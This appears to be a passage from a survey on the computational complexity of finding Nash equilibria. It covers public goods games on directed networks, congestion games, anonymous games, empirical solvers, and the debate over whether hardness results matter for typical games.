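*Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each player can buy a good and share it with a limited number of others. In one example, a group of people have to get to work. Missing work costs 1, getting a lift costs nothing, and driving costs $c$, a number between 0 and 1. Each driver has $k$ empty seats and must offer them to $k$ of the people they could pick up on the way, or to all of those people if there are fewer than $k$. The network is directed because a driver who passes your house may not live near your own route.

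Three people, X, Y and Z, are enough to rule out a pure equilibrium if X can pick up Y, Y can pick up Z, and Z can pick up X. At least one of them has to drive in an equilibrium. If X drives, Y doesn't need to, so Z has to drive, but then X would rather get a lift from Z. The same argument applies if Y or Z drives.

A player with 30 possible passengers and three seats has 4,061 actions, but expected payoffs are easy to compute. For example, if three people each independently offer the player a lift with probability ½, the player gets no lift with probability ⅛, so staying at home has an expected loss of 0.125.

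With one seat per car, an algorithm can find a mixed equilibrium in linear time. Each player chooses in advance whom they would pick up. If nobody has chosen a player, that player drives and their passenger stays at home. The algorithm removes both and repeats the step, because their removal may leave someone else without a possible lift. The players who remain form separate cycles, and each drives with probability $1-c$. If $c=0.4$, they drive 60% of the time, so waiting for a lift fails with probability 0.4 and has the same expected cost as driving.

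Finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard when there are two or more seats. *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* (2024) proves hardness for goods that buyers share with everyone they can. Its proof uses networks in which nobody can share with more than two others, so the result still holds when sharing is limited to two or more. Even a well-supported approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find for any tolerance below ½.

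| Network | Seats | Does a pure equilibrium exist? | Finding a mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| undirected | any number | always, and one is easy to find | easy, since a pure one will do |
| directed, with a route from everyone to everyone else | 1 | in P | linear time |
| any directed network | 1 | NP-complete | linear time |
| any directed network | 2 or more | NP-complete | PPAD-hard |

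In the second row, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when some group with an even number of players is also connected in this way, using only links within the group.

With one seat, the best pure equilibrium has as few drivers as any arrangement that gets everyone to work. That number is $n$ minus the largest number of separate driver-passenger pairs, which a standard matching algorithm computes quickly. One can therefore work out how many drivers the best pure equilibrium would have without being able to tell whether there is one, unless P equals NP. (The worst pure equilibrium can have up to $k+1$ times as many drivers as necessary.)

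On undirected networks, the difficulty depends on how players respond to their neighbours. Gilboa and Nisan (2022), in *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, describe a player by a pattern that gives the best reply for each number of neighbours who contribute to a public good. Klimm and Stahlberg (2023), in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, show that if players want to contribute only when few enough neighbours do, a polynomial number of best replies always leads to a pure equilibrium. But if players want to contribute only when no neighbours or exactly three do, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard.

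### Choosing a route

In a congestion game on a road network, every driver can affect every other, so local tables would be as large as the full table. Still, congestion games always have a pure equilibrium because they are potential games, as Rosenthal showed in 1973. The potential is the sum, over all roads, of the road's delay with one car, with two cars, and so on up to its current number of cars.

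For example, four drivers have a choice of two roads. Road A takes $10x$ minutes with $x$ cars, and road B takes $15+5x$:

| Cars on A and B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 40 | – | 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100 |
| 3 and 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80 |
| 2 and 2 | 20 | 25 | 10 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 75 |

The first driver to switch to B saves 20 minutes and the second saves 5, and the potential falls by the same amounts. Nobody gains from a further switch, so the last row is an equilibrium. The potential can't fall forever, so such moves always end at an equilibrium, but *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) points out that reaching one can take exponentially long.

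Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete if drivers have different starts and destinations. According to *Totally Unimodular Congestion Games* (2015), this is true even if delays grow linearly with traffic. If all drivers have the same start and destination, Fabrikant and colleagues' algorithm finds a pure equilibrium in polynomial time by solving a minimum-cost flow problem. It replaces each road with parallel lanes for one car each, which cost as much as the delay with one car, two cars and so on. In the example, A's lanes cost 10, 20, 30 and 40, and B's cost 20, 25, 30 and 35. The four cheapest cost 10, 20, 20 and 25, so two cars should use each road. The cheapest flow minimises the potential and is therefore an equilibrium. (The algorithm needs the road network. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020)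 notes that the problem is PLS-complete for identical players who choose from arbitrary sets of resources.)

When drivers have different destinations, finding a mixed equilibrium is no harder than finding a pure one, because every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is complete for CLS, the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS, even with linear delays. The question had been open since at least 2006. They proved the same for *network coordination games*, in which each pair of neighbours gets a common payoff from their two actions. Finding a pure equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete. App adoption can take this form, and if some pairs are better off with different apps, starting with no users and letting people join may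 no longer lead to an equilibrium.

Their proof has to work even when no player randomises, because these games always have pure equilibria. The gadgets in the original PPAD proof depend on players randomising. Anagnostides and colleagues start from the problem of finding a point where small changes can't improve a quadratic polynomial, and build a game whose equilibria give such a point in one of two ways. If a "control" player randomises, the probabilities of a group of players linked to that player give the solution. If none does, the control players' actions encode a point on a fine grid that no single step can improve, and rounding turns it into a solution.

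Accepting approximate pure equilibria helps somewhat. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a broad class of delays. When delays are linear, it finds an equilibrium in which no driver can cut their travel time by more than a factor of about 2 by switching routes. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* lowers the factor to about 1.61, so a driver with an hour's journey might still be able to switch to a route that takes 38 minutes. For arbitrary delays, finding an approximate pure equilibrium is PLS-complete whatever the factor.

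### When only numbers matter

In an anonymous game, each player's payoff depends on how many players choose each action, but payoff functions can differ between players. For example, drivers may disagree about how bad a traffic jam is. These games may have no potential function or pure equilibrium, but approximate mixed equilibria are much easier to find than in most games with many players.

Players in an anonymous game randomise independently, so a player's expected payoff from an action depends only on the probability distribution of how many others choose each action. Many strategy profiles produce nearly the same distribution, so an algorithm needs to consider only a limited selection of distributions. It can find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed tolerance and number of actions. *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) shows that the time stays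 polynomial even if the tolerance shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of players. With 10,000 players, a tolerance of $n^{-0.9}$ is about 0.00025.

*On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* proves that, if ETH for PPAD is true, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm exists for precision $1/n$ (0.0001 in this example), even with three actions. The distribution of head counts can reveal more about individual players than the average does. If two people each toss a coin to choose between A and B, the average number at A is 1, the same as if one always chooses A and the other always chooses B. But a payoff of 1 for having both at A has an expected value of ¼ in the first case and 0 in the second. At high enough precision, payoffs like this can isolate individual players' probabilities, which lets the game imitate one with a network.

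Two extensions are useful for real crowds. *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2007) shows that if no single player affects anyone else's payoff much, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate pure equilibrium. *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2008) covers games in which players care about a few neighbours as well as the crowd, provided that these neighbourhoods form separate groups whose size is at most logarithmic in the number of players.

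### What solvers have managed

Some methods work well in practice without any guarantee that they finish quickly. An early example is the method in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2006). It first adds large enough bonuses to the payoffs to make the equilibrium obvious, then gradually removes them and follows the path of the equilibrium as it changes. Each step takes time roughly cubic in the total number of actions, but nobody knows in advance how many steps there will be. Numerical errors can also lead the method off the path and into a cycle, and it then has to start again. The method worked well on square grids, where the growing treewidth soon makes dynamic programming impractical.

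*An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Igwe and colleagues, 2016) found that Lemke's algorithm solves fairly large polymatrix games exactly, and that gradient descent finds good approximations in much larger ones. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) tested two learning algorithms on polymatrix games as a baseline for its own method, in which players can pay each other. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021) introduced ADIDAS, which samples payoffs instead of reading the whole payoff table.

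In *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023) reorganised the payoff table for symmetric games, where all players have the same payoff function, so that graphics processors could calculate with it quickly. With 512 players and four actions, the table needs only 22.5 million head counts (how many players choose each action), compared with about $10^{308}$ profiles. Finding equilibria became about ten thousand times faster. Their search methods can fail, so they run them from up to 100 starting points and keep the results that are close to an equilibrium. In one game with 100 players, the two methods found eleven equilibria in total, but only three were found by both. Games with many actions remain difficult.

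Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, developed a method that is guaranteed to find an equilibrium eventually. It divides the space of mixed strategies into regions and discards any region that it can prove contains no equilibrium. In a test on 96 random graphical games with a time limit of one hour, it solved all of them, while two earlier methods with the same kind of guarantee ran out of time on 77 and 76 of them.

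| Source | Type of game | Largest size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* | local tables | 45 players, 3 actions | error at most $10^{-12}$; 29% of all games needed restarts |
| the same paper, on an earlier solver by Vickrey and Koller | local tables | 400 players | error up to 2% of the highest payoff |
| *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* | choosing strategies for the board game Diplomacy | 7 players, 21 actions | approximate equilibrium of a game with 1.8 billion profiles |
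| Wiedenbeck and Brinkman | symmetric | 512 players, 4 actions | 100 searches in reasonable time |
| Černý and colleagues | full table | 6 players, 6 actions | all games solved within an hour |
| *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* | polymatrix | 256 players | remaining gain from deviating of 0.004 to 0.0065 on random networks |

The game sizes in this table mostly reflect how the payoffs are written. The method of Černý and colleagues stops at six players largely because its input is the full payoff table, even though the test games have a network structure.

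### Worst cases and typical games

These successes support the common objection that hardness results depend on contrived games that hardly ever occur. When Černý and colleagues looked for test cases, they generated games of five standard types with up to six players and six actions. In almost all of these games, a simple search through the pure profiles found one at or close to equilibrium within two seconds. Only the random graphical games regularly required players to randomise. Large two-player games with random payoffs are usually easy too, because they tend to have an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions.

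For pure equilibria, random payoffs make the question easy in a different way. If 1,000 separate pairs of players have two actions each and random payoffs, each pair lacks a pure equilibrium with probability ⅛, so the whole game has one with probability $(7/8)^{1000}$, or about $10^{-58}$. *Connectivity and equilibrium in random games* (2011) shows that, on any large network with a fixed limit on neighbours, a pure equilibrium almost never exists. A simple algorithm can usually prove this by finding a small group of players who can't all be playing best responses, whatever the others do. On a random network of 10,000 players, a pure equilibrium is very unlikely if players have four neighbours on average, but its probability is roughly 63% if they have more than about 18, the same as when every player affects every other.

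But real payoffs aren't random, and the hard games don't seem to be isolated exceptions. *Smoothed analysis* tests whether they are by changing an arbitrary game's payoffs slightly at random and measuring the average running time. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) calls the outlook for mixed equilibria of general games "rather bleak". *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) proves that small random changes speed up the search, but the time is still exponential in the number of actions. The results are better for network coordination games. *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (2018) shows that after such changes, moves that improve a player's payoff usually reach a pure equilibrium in polynomial time, if every player is connected to every other and the number of actions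 is fixed.

Defenders of hardness results also have an argument that doesn't depend on how common hard games are. Economists use equilibria to predict what people will do. If people following some simple rule always reached an equilibrium in a reasonable time, a computer could find it just as fast by simulating them. So if the problem is hard, no such rule exists, and it is unclear why players should reach an equilibrium. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* likewise concludes that the PLS-completeness results "significantly question" the importance of pure equilibria as a description of rational behaviour.

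*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) describes two rules for adjusting strategies that converge to a mixed equilibrium, but proves that computing the next adjustment is intractable under standard complexity assumptions. It conjectures that if a rule with quickly computable adjustments converged in every game, P would equal PPAD.

This reply answers the claim that players always reach an equilibrium, since one hard family of games is enough to refute it. It doesn't show that players fail to reach one in a particular game. In the app game, people who simply respond to their contacts reach one in at most $n$ rounds. The reply also doesn't rule out that most players end up satisfied. If nobody depends on more than two others, the algorithm of Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos can satisfy about three-quarters of the players.

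Conversely, an equilibrium that is easy to compute can be a poor prediction. Cimini (2014), in *Evolutionary network games*, studied a public goods game in which one contributor per neighbourhood is enough. On an undirected network, one can find a pure equilibrium by going through the players in any order and having each contribute unless a neighbour already does. Players in Cimini's model reached equilibria when they chose best replies, but not when they imitated more successful neighbours.
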